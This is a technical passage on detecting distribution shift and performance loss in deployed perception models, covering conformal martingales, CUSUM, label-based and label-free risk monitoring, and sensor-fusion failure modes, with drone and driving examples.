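CUSUM's averages depend on the shape of the score distribution, and a false alarm will come eventually even with a very high h. A test martingale can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, without any assumption about that shape. It is the running capital of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets on every new frame against the claim that nothing has changed. The gambler can never go into debt, and the odds are fair if the claim is true, so the expected capital then stays at 1. If the capital grows very large, the claim is probably false.

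Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the gambler stops as soon as the capital reaches 1/ε, and this happens with probability q when nothing has changed. The expected capital is then at least q · (1/ε). Since fair bets keep the expected capital at 1, q is at most ε. A monitor that raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the stream.

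Conformal martingales use ranks to construct bets that are fair whatever the distribution of the scores. The monitor ranks each new score among all the scores so far and converts the rank to a number p between 0 and 1. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, then p is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The monitor can therefore bet fairly by multiplying its capital by any function f(p) that is never negative and averages 1 over the range. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) uses f(p) = 0.15 · p^(−0.85) in its simulations. A p of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 7.5, and a p of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.27. The software library in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) includes several betting schemes of this kind to complement its tests for single anomalies.

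### Telling recent images from older ones

A rank is only as informative as the score behind it. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, replaced the fixed score with a neural network that learns what is changing. The network receives two images in random order, one new and one from before deployment, and has to pick the newer one. If nothing has changed, it is right half the time, however good it is. If S is the number of correct answers in the first n pairs, the capital is

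M(n) = e^S / ((1 + e)/2)^n.

Each correct answer multiplies the capital by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54, two factors that average 1. The monitor raises an alert when the capital reaches 100, which keeps the chance of a false alert at or below 1 percent. After each answer, the monitor adds the new image to the set of recent images and trains the network a little further, which took less than two seconds on a laptop.

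Under the formula, the fastest possible alert takes 13 correct answers in a row. The capital grows in the long run only if the network is right more than 62 percent of the time, so a shift that the network can barely detect may never trigger an alert.

The main experiment used a flight simulator in which an aircraft steered along a runway by camera. Its perception model was trained only on images from clear mornings. The researchers trained the monitor on images from mornings and afternoons, then gave it evening images in order, one from each taxi run. They repeated the test 100 times and compared the method with two conformal martingales. In a separate check, the aircraft consistently failed to stay on the runway after about 6:20 pm.

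| Method | Average number of images before the alert | Average time of the alert | Missed shifts in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency prediction | 14.45 | 5:12 pm | 0 |
| Conformal martingale on network features | 37.44 | 5:30 pm | 1 |
| Conformal martingale on raw images | 161.18 | 7:25 pm | 34 |

The average of 14.45 is close to the minimum of 13, so the network must have recognised evening images almost from the start. When the researchers tilted the camera slightly, the alert came after 21.8 images on average. In 300 trials without a shift, the method raised two false alerts (0.67 percent).

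A hardware test used a small robot that floats over a smooth table and docks by looking at a printed target. White strips covered a little more of the target after each docking. The monitor raised an alert at the 21st docking and the robot failed at the 30th. Neither conformal martingale gave any warning before the failure. The test shows that the monitor can give early warning on hardware, but a single sequence can't measure how reliably it does so.

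The learned network was not always the fastest to detect a shift. On small photographs with compression damage, it needed about 313 images, while the conformal martingale on network features needed 117. With artificial fog on the same photographs, the learned network needed 24.5 images and the martingale on raw images needed 27.8, so the large advantage in the runway test does not hold for every shift.

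The method's greatest limitation for a drone is that it uses one image per episode, such as a flight or a taxi run, so collecting fifteen images takes fifteen flights. Luo and colleagues intend it for changes that develop gradually over many episodes, and say it should not trigger an intervention during a single episode. A fleet could collect the images faster, since fifteen drones flying at once would provide fifteen episodes.

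### Changes that come late or very early

A martingale's guarantee covers only false alarms, and the delay before it detects a real change can be very long. The gambler's expected capital stays at 1 in normal conditions, but this average includes a few extremely lucky runs. In a typical run with the function f(p) above, the capital falls by almost two thirds per normal frame and is around 10^(−45) after 100 frames. When a real change comes, the capital has to recover from this whole loss before it can reach 100.

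Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that with a single gambler, the detection delay can grow in proportion to the normal period before the change. In one of their examples, the delay is at least about 9 percent of that period, which would mean more than five minutes after an hour of normal flight. They solve this by starting a new gambler at every frame and dividing one unit of initial capital among them. A gambler who starts just before the change has lost almost nothing, so the delay grows only with the logarithm of the normal period. The false-alarm guarantee still holds because the total starting capital is 1. In simulations with a shift of 1.2 standard deviations, the median delay for the latest change time tested was about 350 times shorter than with a single gambler.

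Alternatively, every gambler can start with a capital of 1. The total starting capital is then unlimited and a false alarm becomes possible at any time, but the average run length to a false alarm is still at least as long as the user requests. If the monitor follows only the most successful gambler and uses one fixed betting function, the logarithm of that gambler's capital follows the CUSUM rule, with ln f(p) in place of x(t) − k. *Testing randomness* (2019) defines such a conformal CUSUM with repeated alarms, and *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (2024) proves its false-alarm guarantee.

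A fixed betting function needs only one update per frame. The most general version by Bhattacharyya and Ramdas learns the betting function, and the algorithm as written does work per frame that grows with the square of the number of frames so far. After an hour at 10 frames a second, each new frame would need about 650 million updates, so a drone would need a simplified version.

A very early change can go undetected. If the drone meets fog after 50 frames and stays in it, foggy frames soon outnumber clear ones, and each new foggy frame gets an ordinary rank. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that no method can both limit the chance of a false alarm for every possible distribution and guarantee detection of every change that comes after a fixed number of normal frames. Ranking new frames against a large stored reference set makes a missed change less likely, because the comparison no longer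 depends on the few clear frames from that flight.

### Correlated frames

All these guarantees assume independent or exchangeable data, and consecutive video frames are neither. In an example from Bourazas, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 3.5 should raise a false alarm every 200 observations, but it raises one every 38 if neighbouring observations have a correlation of 0.5.

The standard remedy is to predict each score from the previous ones and run CUSUM on the prediction errors, which are nearly independent. This restores the false-alarm rate but weakens the signal, because after a lasting shift the predictions rise too. If each score depends only on the one before it, with correlation ρ, a shift of one standard deviation in the scores becomes a shift of

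√((1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ))

standard deviations in the errors. For a ρ of 0.5 this is 0.58, and the delay with k = 0.5 and h = 5 rises from 10 frames to about 28. For a ρ of 0.9 it is 0.23, and the delay is about 160 frames, or 16 seconds at 10 frames a second. The one-second detection in the worked case is therefore too optimistic for real video. Luo and colleagues avoid the problem by taking one image per episode.

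### Slow drift and recurring conditions

Some monitors compare new frames with a moving reference set, such as the last hour of data, so that they adapt to harmless changes, but they also adapt to harmful changes that are slow enough. Suppose plants grow in front of a farm robot's camera and its scores rise by one standard deviation a day. The average frame in a one-hour reference set is 30 minutes old, so new scores are only 0.02 standard deviations higher than the reference. CUSUM subtracts 0.5 from every score, so a difference this small cannot build up. After a week, the scores are seven standard deviations away from the training data, but the drift itself has not triggered an alarm.

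A fixed reference set would reveal this drift within the first day. Cobb and colleagues consider it more useful for detecting departures from a model's training data. But a lasting, harmless change keeps triggering alarms until someone updates the set. A system can use both a fixed set to measure distance from the training data and a moving set to detect sudden changes.

Both kinds of monitor have trouble at night. A monitor with a daytime reference set raises an alarm every evening, and if it resets after each alarm, it keeps raising them until morning. Adding night images to the set does not fully solve this, because a window of only night images still differs from a set that is half day and half night. Martingales have the same problem because night images arrive in long blocks, so the data are not exchangeable. A simple solution is to keep one reference set for each recurring condition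 and choose between them by the clock or a light sensor. *WATCH* (2025) offers a more flexible solution, a conformal martingale that weights the data in its ranking to allow for a distribution shift.

### Changes shorter than the window

A brief change can end before the monitor has enough evidence to detect it. Suppose fog affects 10 frames and raises their scores by one standard deviation. If all 10 fall in a window of 16 independent frames, a test of the average at the 5 percent level detects the change about 80 percent of the time. In a window of 64 frames, the 54 normal ones bring the average closer to its usual value, and the detection rate falls to about 35 percent. CUSUM has no fixed window, but with a threshold of h = 10 it can also miss the change, because the 10 frames raise the sum by only about 5 and it falls back to zero after the fog passes.

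Lowering h or shortening the window brings back the false alarms. Some methods run several window lengths in parallel, which covers both brief and lasting changes but adds tests whose false alarms the developer has to control. At 15 metres a second, the drone crosses a 15-metre patch of fog in ten frames and would be back in clear air before most sequential alarms could sound.

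## Judging whether a change harms the model

An alarm from a window test or CUSUM means that the inputs or their scores have changed, but not that the model's error has risen by more than the tolerance. A test for harm has to measure or estimate the error itself.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used the arrival of COVID-19 to check whether drift alarms coincide with changes in measured performance. They had 239,235 chest X-rays, taken between 2016 and 2020, from 78,542 adult patients of a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. Their classifier, fine-tuned on 10,000 images from early 2016, detected 14 findings, such as pneumonia. To detect drift, they used a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test to compare 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one,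 leaving a 30-day gap between the periods. The test used 512 image features and the classifier's 14 outputs.

The test detected the start and end of the first wave, though with a delay. The classifier's average AUROC across the findings hardly changed.

That doesn't prove the shift was harmless. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the AUROC covered only findings the classifier was trained to detect. AUROC also ignores the threshold at which a classifier reports a finding, so it can stay level while the classifier misclassifies more patients. The labels may also be unreliable, because a program extracted them from the radiologists' written reports. Kore and colleagues warn that a shift can distort such labels and hide a real loss of performance.

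An average score can also hide a decline in one category. When the researchers artificially raised the share of patients from one hospital, the combined scores changed by less than 3 percent, but scores for individual findings changed more. Similarly, a drone's average detection score could stay level while its detector gets worse at spotting pedestrians.

The drift test also missed some changes in the patient mix. With 4,000 images in each group, it detected a 5 percent increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it didn't detect an increase in patients over 65 until that increase reached 30 percent. With 500 images, it never detected an increase in male patients, even at the largest increase tested.

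Kore and colleagues recommend monitoring the inputs even where labels are available, partly because an outdated review sample can misstate the error rate. Suppose reviewers check 90 city images and 10 farmland images a week, and a drone's detector gets 8 percent of city images and 20 percent of farmland images wrong. The measured error is 9.2 percent. If 90 percent of the drone's images now show farmland, its true error is 18.8 percent, but reviewing the old mix of images still gives 9.2 percent.

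### Changed features with unchanged outputs

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, constructed a shift that could do no harm. In two chest X-ray classifiers with 1,024 features and 18 outputs, they altered the features only in combinations that cancel out in the final layer, so the outputs stayed the same to 13 decimal places. A window test on the features raised an alarm in all six trials, while a test on the outputs raised none.

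They also did the reverse, moving the outputs by a set amount with the smallest change in the features. In the first two classifiers, the feature test detected five of six such changes. In two classifiers with newer designs, it missed all six. Four of those missed changes worsened the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true answers.

Results were similar for ordinary image changes, such as blur, noise and altered brightness. The feature test raised an alarm in 97 percent of cases and the output test in 52 percent. But the size of the feature change predicted the rise in the Brier score no better than guessing the average rise under other kinds of image change. The average change in the predicted probabilities did much better, with less than half the guess's prediction error, but it did worse than the guess at predicting losses in AUROC.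 Developers therefore have to decide which kind of error matters before they choose a monitor.

Neither test can detect a pure concept shift, such as a road sign that gets a new meaning, because the features and outputs stay the same while the error rises.

### Risk monitoring

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test the error directly, using true labels for at least some of the new inputs. Their method first sets a cautious upper limit on the normal error. If the model gets a share r of n labelled reference images wrong, Hoeffding's inequality gives the upper bound

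U = r + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

The true normal error exceeds U with a probability of at most δ. As labels for new images arrive, the monitor computes the running error, the average since monitoring began, and a lower bound L(t) on it. This bound has to hold at every time t at once, because the monitor checks it again and again. The monitor raises an alarm when

L(t) > U + ε,

where ε is the tolerance. If the true running error never exceeds the normal error by more than ε, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most the sum of the error probabilities allowed for the two bounds. The guarantee holds for any kind of shift, including one that continues to change, as long as the labelled images are independent.

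Suppose the drone's detector gets 10 percent of 1,000 reference images wrong, the tolerance is 5 points and δ is 5 percent. Hoeffding's margin is then 3.9 points, so the alarm level is 18.9 percent. If fog raises the error to 18 percent, the shift is harmful by the operator's definition, but the monitor will not flag it however many labels it collects, because the lower bound approaches 18 percent and exceeds it only in the rare runs in which the bound fails.

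With 10,000 reference images, the margin shrinks to 1.2 points and the alarm level falls to 16.2 percent, so the monitor can flag the shift. To do so, L(t) must still come within 1.8 points of the true error. By Hoeffding's formula, that takes about 4,700 labels for a single planned check, and more for a bound that holds at all times.

Tighter bounds help when the errors vary little. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, such a bound had a margin of about 2.5 points with 1,000 reference samples. That margin would put the alarm level in the drone example at 17.5 percent. An error of 18 percent would then trigger the alarm, but only after about 16,000 labels.

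Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the method on a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. Of the distortions they applied, only moving the digits within the frame was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest to a person. They also tried the method on small photographs with three densities of fog added. For these, the model gave each image a set of possible labels, and an error meant that the set lacked the right label. With a tolerance of 5 points, only the densest fog was consistently harmful.

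MAPIE, an open-source Python library, implements the method. Its tutorial *Detect harmful shifts with RiskMonitoring* works through a case with an upper bound of 8 percent and an alarm level of 13 percent.

### Adding machine-made labels

True labels are scarce, while unlabelled images are plentiful. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let a second model label the rest and use the few true labels to correct its bias. At each step, they estimate the error as

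η · A + B − η · C.

A is the error on the unlabelled images, measured against the machine-made labels. B and C are both errors on the labelled images, with B measured against the true labels and C against the machine-made ones. The weight η controls how much the estimate relies on the second model.

For example, suppose η is 1. Measured against the machine-made labels, the detector's error is 12 percent on the unlabelled images and 11 percent on the labelled ones. The true error on the labelled images is 18 percent, so the machine-made labels understate it by 7 points, and the corrected estimate is 12 + (18 − 11) = 19 percent.

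On average, the estimate is right however poor the second model is, provided that the labelled and unlabelled images come from the same conditions. A good second model makes the estimate less variable, which brings the lower bound closer to the true error. If u is the true error on an image and v the error judged by the machine-made label, the best weight for n labelled and N unlabelled images is

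η = Cov(u, v) / ((1 + n/N) · Var(v)).

Zhang and colleagues estimate it from recent data. If the machine-made labels carry no information about the true errors, the covariance is zero and the monitor uses only the true labels. With the extension, a single estimate can lie between −η and 1 + η instead of between 0 and 1, and the wider range requires a wider margin. A mediocre second model can therefore delay the alarm.

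In the main image experiment, the noise on small photographs gradually increased. Each step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled images, and the settings allowed a fairly high 25 percent chance of a false alarm. The true running error crossed the limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 800 with true labels only and at about step 760 with machine-made labels added, which cut the delay by a fifth. A method with no true labels raised no alarm.

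In a variant that measured squared error, the monitored model labelled the images itself, and the alarms came at about steps 760 and 790. The quality of the separate labelling model made more difference in a test on a question-answering language model, where the error crossed the limit at step 280. The average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of five labelling models and at step 450 with the strongest.

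### Sudden changes after a long normal period

The running error includes every image since monitoring began, so a long normal period dilutes a sudden change. Suppose the drone's detector has an error of 10 percent for an hour in clear air, then 30 percent in fog. The running error takes 20 minutes in the fog to pass 15 percent, and 48 minutes to reach the alarm level of 18.9 percent from the example above. More labels would not shorten this delay, because it comes from including the clear-air images in the average.

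Podkopaev and Ramdas describe the same remedy as for martingales, starting a new test at every time step. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average run length to a false alarm is at least 1/δ. With a δ of 5 percent, that guarantees an average of only 20 steps, so δ needs to be much smaller. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also treats harm as a change at an unknown time, and shows that the expected detection delay is shorter when the rise in error is larger.

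Other methods, such as the one Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) propose in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, track the current error instead of the running average. Zhang and colleagues use the running average because they want alarms for lasting degradation and not for brief lapses. The running average changes too slowly for a drone that enters fog at 15 metres a second, so it is better suited to detecting slow decline across many flights.

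### Where true labels can come from

A perception system rarely receives correct labels for its data immediately. Radar labels typically require manual checks, confirmation from other sources or later analysis, all of which take time and money, according to Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*.

A moving system can label some of its own earlier images. A speck 300 metres ahead of a drone may be an obvious tractor at 30 metres, and the software can trace it back through the video to check what the detector reported at first. At 15 metres a second, that label arrives 18 seconds late and takes almost no extra work. But only objects that the drone approached and eventually recognised get labels, so a car that stays hidden in fog at every distance never gets one. Fifty earlier frames of one tractor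 are also much less useful than images of fifty different objects.

Another sensor can also supply labels. If the radar shows a solid object where the camera's detector reported an empty field, the detector has probably missed it. This check is weak when fog degrades both sensors.

In a third experiment, on a radio receiver, Zhang and colleagues took their labels from symbols that the transmitter regularly sends and the receiver knows in advance. Each symbol tests the model without extra labelling. A drone could use landmarks at surveyed positions in the same way, such as the marker on its landing pad, although finding the marker is weak evidence that it can find tractors.

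Human review can cover every kind of object, but it is slow. At ten seconds an image, the 4,700 labels in the example would take 13 hours. A fleet of 100 drones could supply the images in a day if each sent 47. The images should be chosen at random. If reviewers checked only low-confidence images, they would overestimate the error rate and miss the confident mistakes. The correction for machine-made labels would also fail, because the labelled images would no longer represent the unlabelled ones. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses a small random sample of labelled inputs to bound the error over a recent window.

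### Accuracy estimates without labels

The simplest way to estimate a model's accuracy without labels is to average its confidence on new images. This works if the model is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that it is right on 90 percent of the images to which it gives a confidence of 0.9. But after a shift, accuracy often falls while confidence stays high.

Zang and colleagues measured how inaccurate error rates estimated from average confidence can be. They trained eight detectors, each on one of 71 hourly radar recordings of the sea off Yantai, China, and tested each detector on the other 70. When the task was to tell targets from sea clutter, the estimates were off by an average of 32 percentage points, with high and low error rates weighted equally. They were mostly too low. Estimates based on how many outputs fell below a calibrated confidence threshold were still off by 27 points.

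Calibrating each class separately can improve such estimates. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) point out that networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, so applying one correction to all classes can make these differences worse. Their tool, MOVAL, also estimates measures other than accuracy. This matters for segmentation, where a model that labels every pixel as background is 99 percent accurate if objects fill 1 percent of the image. Compared with earlier methods, MOVAL reduced the estimation error by 43 percent on real-world classification tasks and by more than half on segmentation. It still has to be calibrated with normal data.

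Another approach trains a second model and estimates the error as the share of images on which the two disagree. Zang and colleagues explain that this estimate can be too low because models with the same design and training data often make the same mistakes. If two detectors both wrongly report an empty field in fog, for example, they agree and the estimate misses the error. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises most existing estimators for using evidence only from the model being evaluated, and adds a foundation model (a large, broadly trained model) as an outside source.

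Zang and colleagues' own method estimates error using the class proportions in the training data. Suppose half the training examples were targets, but the detector now labels 90 of 100 echoes as clutter and 10 as targets, each with a confidence of 0.99. The average confidence implies an error of 1 percent. But if half the echoes still come from targets, at least 40 of the detector's labels must be wrong. The method assigns a new label to each output, keeping the training proportions and making the total mismatch between outputs and new labels as small as possible. The average mismatch is the estimated error, which is 40.2 percent in this example.

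On the sea recordings, this method's estimates were off by 3.8 points, and those of a version less sensitive to extreme outputs were off by 2.2. With five classes, the errors rose to 9.5 and 6.2 points. Both versions did far better than average confidence, but they depend on the class proportions staying roughly the same. If most of the ships in the example had left, all 100 labels could be right and the estimate would still be 40 percent.

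No method can avoid this kind of dependence. For example, a drone's detector might label 100 identical grey images of thick fog "empty" in each of two fields. If the fog hides a car in 10 of the images from the first field and 60 from the second, the true error is 10 percent in the first and 60 percent in the second. The images, features, confidence scores and agreement between models are the same for both fields, so any estimate computed from them must also be the same.

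*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that, for models that output sets of labels, unlabelled inputs cannot show which labels go with the new input distribution without an assumption linking the old data to the new. Collecting more of them only describes the input distribution more precisely. The proof does not rule out guarantees under a pure covariate shift or a pure label shift, since each supplies such a link, but the developer then has to know which kind of shift has occurred.

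### A changed population or a broken data pipeline

The same change in the data can call for opposite assumptions, depending on its cause. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. Recorded listening may fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because a software fault fills the records with zeros, while the customers behave as before.

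They compared two ways of estimating the model's performance without new labels. Reweighting gives more weight to labelled reference records that resemble the new data, and assumes similar records still have the same chance of each outcome. Pairing matches each new record with a reference record and uses that record's label, which assumes only the recording has changed. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false positives.

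| What had changed | Assuming no loss | Reweighting | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The recording of the data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked only for the change it assumed. When both had changed, doing nothing beat either of them.

The tests used customer records, but the same ambiguity can arise in a drone's images. If they suddenly look redder, the drone may have flown over red soil, or a software update may have swapped two colour channels. Red soil may require new training images, but a channel swap requires a software fix, because retraining on the faulty images would build the fault into the model.

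Leest and colleagues propose recording what each stage of the pipeline does, so that engineers can reproduce a known fault on labelled reference data. For the drone, engineers would swap the same two channels in the reference images and count the detector's mistakes. The labels remain valid because the objects in the images have not changed. If the population has changed instead, they can reweight the errors, as in the earlier example, where reweighting the city and farmland errors gives the correct 18.8 percent if the detector's error on each kind of landscape has not changed. If both changes occur together, engineers have to reproduce the fault and reweight the errors, and any unrecorded fault will still distort the estimate.

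## How change detection fails when several sensors are combined

The monitors described so far each examine one stream of data. A vehicle with a camera, a lidar and a radar produces several streams, and its perception model usually combines them. In a common design, a network places the features from every sensor on a shared overhead map of the scene and detects objects on that map. Extra sensors give a monitor more evidence, but they also allow faults that can't be detected by examining any single stream.

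### Three places for a detector

A change detector can examine each sensor separately, the features after fusion, or the disagreement between sensors.

Per-sensor detectors compare each sensor's data with its own reference set, so an alarm shows which sensor's data has changed. But they miss faults that change only the relation between sensors. For example, if a knock turns a camera by two degrees, its images still look normal.

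A detector that runs on the fused features monitors the same data the perception model uses. It can detect a change in how the sensors' readings relate, but its alarm does not show which sensor caused it. It can also miss the loss of a sensor that has little influence on the fused features.

A disagreement detector compares the sensors' results, for example by counting the objects that only one sensor detects. It misses changes that affect the sensors in the same way. It works best with different kinds of sensor, which a camera-only system such as Tesla's lacks.

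*Extremely Simple Multimodal Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Segmentation* (2025) reports that the first benchmark for out-of-distribution detection with several types of input identified disagreement between them as a key indicator. But Doorenbos, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Multi-Modal Action Recognition*, found that this disagreement was a weak signal on its own. Their networks classified video clips of human actions once from the images, once from the motion between frames, and once from both together. On normal clips, the combined prediction followed almost exactly from the two separate ones, so they scored each new clip by how far its combined prediction departed from that pattern.

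The threshold was set to accept 95 percent of familiar clips. At that setting, this score accepted fewer unfamiliar clips than plain disagreement did, by 9.9 percentage points when all the clips came from one collection and by 16 points when the unfamiliar clips came from another. Combined with two other scores, it still accepted 64 percent of the unfamiliar clips in the harder, single-collection test. A driving system might behave differently, because its sensors differ from each other more than images and motion from the same video do.

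### Two readings and their correlation

Suppose a camera and a lidar each estimate the distance to the nearest obstacle. Standardised like the scores in the CUSUM example, their readings x and y each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Both depend on the same scene, so their correlation ρ is high, say 0.9. The variance of their difference is

Var(x − y) = 1 + 1 − 2ρ = 0.2.

Now the lidar slips out of alignment and measures the distance to other objects, so the correlation falls to zero. Each sensor's readings still have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so neither per-sensor detector raises an alarm. But the variance of the difference rises from 0.2 to 2.0. If the disagreement detector's limit is three times the usual standard deviation of the difference, the share of differences outside it rises from 0.3 percent to 34 percent.

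Fog has the opposite effect if it adds the same bias b to both readings:

(x + b) − (y + b) = x − y.

The difference stays the same however large b is, so the disagreement detector cannot respond. The per-sensor detectors can respond, but the second sensor hardly helps. By the formula for correlated video frames, averaging two readings with a correlation of 0.9 multiplies the separation by √(2/1.9), an improvement of about 3 percent.

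A Mahalanobis distance on the pair of readings covers both cases, but it is much more sensitive to shifts in opposite directions. If both sensors shift by one standard deviation in the same direction, the score is 1.05. If they shift by the same amount in opposite directions, it is 20. The effect of real fog usually falls between these extremes. If fog biases the camera by two standard deviations and the lidar by one, the difference between the readings moves by one unit, which is 2.2 times its normal standard deviation.

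### Common-mode failure

In a common-mode failure, one cause degrades several sensors at once (or several vehicles, when a whole fleet drives into the same fog). Engineers add sensors partly in the hope that they will fail independently. If two sensors each miss one object in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both will miss the same object only once in 100 million.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) relies on sensor errors being approximately independent, because without further assumptions a developer would need more than a billion hours of driving to demonstrate the required safety. It acknowledges that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but argues that the two sensors make different mistakes. A camera may miss an object, whereas a lidar may report a ghost object caused by reflections from particles in the air. A disagreement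 detector could catch either mistake.

Lidar can also miss objects in fog. A lidar usually finds an object by picking out peaks in the returning light, and *Fog-FWL* (2026) reports that this step discards most returns from objects in dense artificial fog. If the camera misses the same object, both sensors show an empty road and the disagreement detector raises no alert. Rain can also shorten a lidar's range, as in an example from Gadd's *Handling change during operation* where rain increases from 0 to 17 millimetres an hour.

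In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) report measurements that can be used to check the independence assumption on ordinary driving data. They ran one detector on camera images and another on lidar data from nuScenes, a public collection of city driving, and checked which detectors found each of 187,544 labelled objects. Both found 37.8 percent of the objects, only the camera detector found 8.6 percent, only the lidar detector found 22.4 percent, and neither found 31.2 percent.

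The camera detector therefore missed 53.6 percent of the objects and the lidar detector 39.8 percent. If these misses were independent, 21.3 percent of the objects would have been missed by both. The actual figure is about one and a half times as high, partly because faraway objects are hard for both detectors. But even within 10 metres, both detectors missed 5.2 percent of the same objects, compared with the 2.9 percent expected if the misses were independent.

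Disagreement detectors have a second problem, because the same figures show that 31 percent of objects in normal data were detected by only one of the two sensors. The rate of disagreement also depends on the objects in the scene: 16.8 percent of traffic cones were detected only by the camera, compared with 2.9 percent of trucks. A car entering roadworks could therefore set off a disagreement alarm even though both sensors are working normally. Separate reference values for each type of object and distance would reduce such alarms.

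Running more models on the same camera does not remove the common cause of failure either. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) measured the disagreement among five detectors that processed the same images, and found that fog and a low sun did the most harm. But as in the earlier example of two detectors in fog, models that all miss the same car still agree, so measuring their disagreement does not reveal the error.

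*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that sensors feeding one shared model overlap but are not independent, and recommends separate channels that can each drive the car alone. Separation removes shared software faults, but fog can still affect both channels. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) concludes that different inputs do not guarantee independent errors either. Its experiments used networks given views of digits from different directions, and it cautions that the results do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar.

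### A strong sensor that hides a weak one

In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) tested fusion models with one type of sensor removed at a time. On nuScenes, seven standard models had a mean average precision of 66.8 to 70.9 with all their sensors. With all six cameras removed, they scored 56.2 to 62.4. Without lidar, they scored 0.0 or 0.1. A camera-only detector scored 32.6, so the images contained useful information that the fusion models could not use. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to training, which makes the network depend too much on the lidar.

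This dependence can hide a complete camera failure. Suppose a fused feature is 0.9 times a lidar reading plus 0.1 times an independent camera reading. If the camera reading shifts by three standard deviations, a detector on the camera alone would respond at once. The fused feature shifts by only 0.3, about a third of its standard deviation, which is too small for the earlier CUSUM, with its k of 0.5, to detect quickly. The vehicle may keep performing well and give no warning, even though it has lost its only backup for the lidar.

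Partial damage can be just as hard to notice. In *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), a fusion model coped well with most kinds of damaged images. Dark images lowered its nuScenes detection score, a combined measure from 0 to 1, from 0.6928 to 0.6787. A drop that small is easy to overlook, even though adding the camera now made detection worse than using lidar alone.

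### Missing, frozen and misaligned data

When a sensor stops sending data, software often fills the gap with zeros. As Zhang and colleagues explain, this severely shifts the distribution of the combined features. A monitor on those features may then report a drastic change in the environment when the scene has not changed. A monitor can also mistake a real change for a sensor failure. For example, a drone flying too high for its lidar to reach the ground records an empty scan even though the lidar works. The monitor can tell the two cases apart by reading a status flag with each sensor's data before it runs any statistical test.

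A frozen camera is harder to notice because it keeps sending data. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists frozen frames and delays among the faults that arise before sensor data are combined and that redundant sensors may not correct. A frozen image of a clear morning still matches a reference set of clear mornings, so comparing them does not reveal the fault. Checking for exact repetition is simpler and works better, because sensor noise makes any two separately captured images slightly different. Timestamps can reveal a delay if the sensors' clocks agree.

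A calibration fault means that the software has the wrong position or angle for a sensor. According to the same paper, each sensor still appears healthy, and giving one of them less weight does not remove the offset. An angular error of one degree shifts the apparent position of an object 50 metres away by 0.87 metres, about half the width of a car. Delays cause similar errors. If a camera image arrives 0.1 seconds late while the drone turns at 30 degrees a second, objects 50 metres away appear 2.6 metres out of place. Hovering in front of a stationary scene helps to tell the two faults apart, because the timing error disappears and the calibration error remains.

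A disagreement detector is the natural choice for both faults, but it has to tolerate small errors that are always present. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, allowed for such errors when they trained a fusion model on public driving data. They matched each lidar and radar feature to the best position within a five-by-five area of the image's feature map, rather than to one exact position, which raised the model's average precision from 80.2 to 82.0. A seven-by-seven area lowered it to 79.4 because the search then paired features that did not belong together. The tolerance of a disagreement detector needs a similar balance, since too little causes false alarms and too much hides real misalignment.

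### False alarms from many detectors

Suppose a car has six cameras, five radars and a lidar, each with a detector that raises a false alarm in 1 percent of windows. If the false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in a given window is

1 − 0.99^12 = 11.4 percent.

If all twelve detectors always responded together, the chance would be 1 percent. Real sensors fall between this case and full independence because they share the same scene.

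To keep the total false alarm rate at 1 percent, the Bonferroni correction would allow each detector false alarms in only about 0.08 percent of windows. For scores that follow a bell curve, this raises the alarm threshold from 2.3 to 3.1 standard deviations. A detector's chance of catching a shift of two standard deviations in one window drops from 37 to 13 percent.

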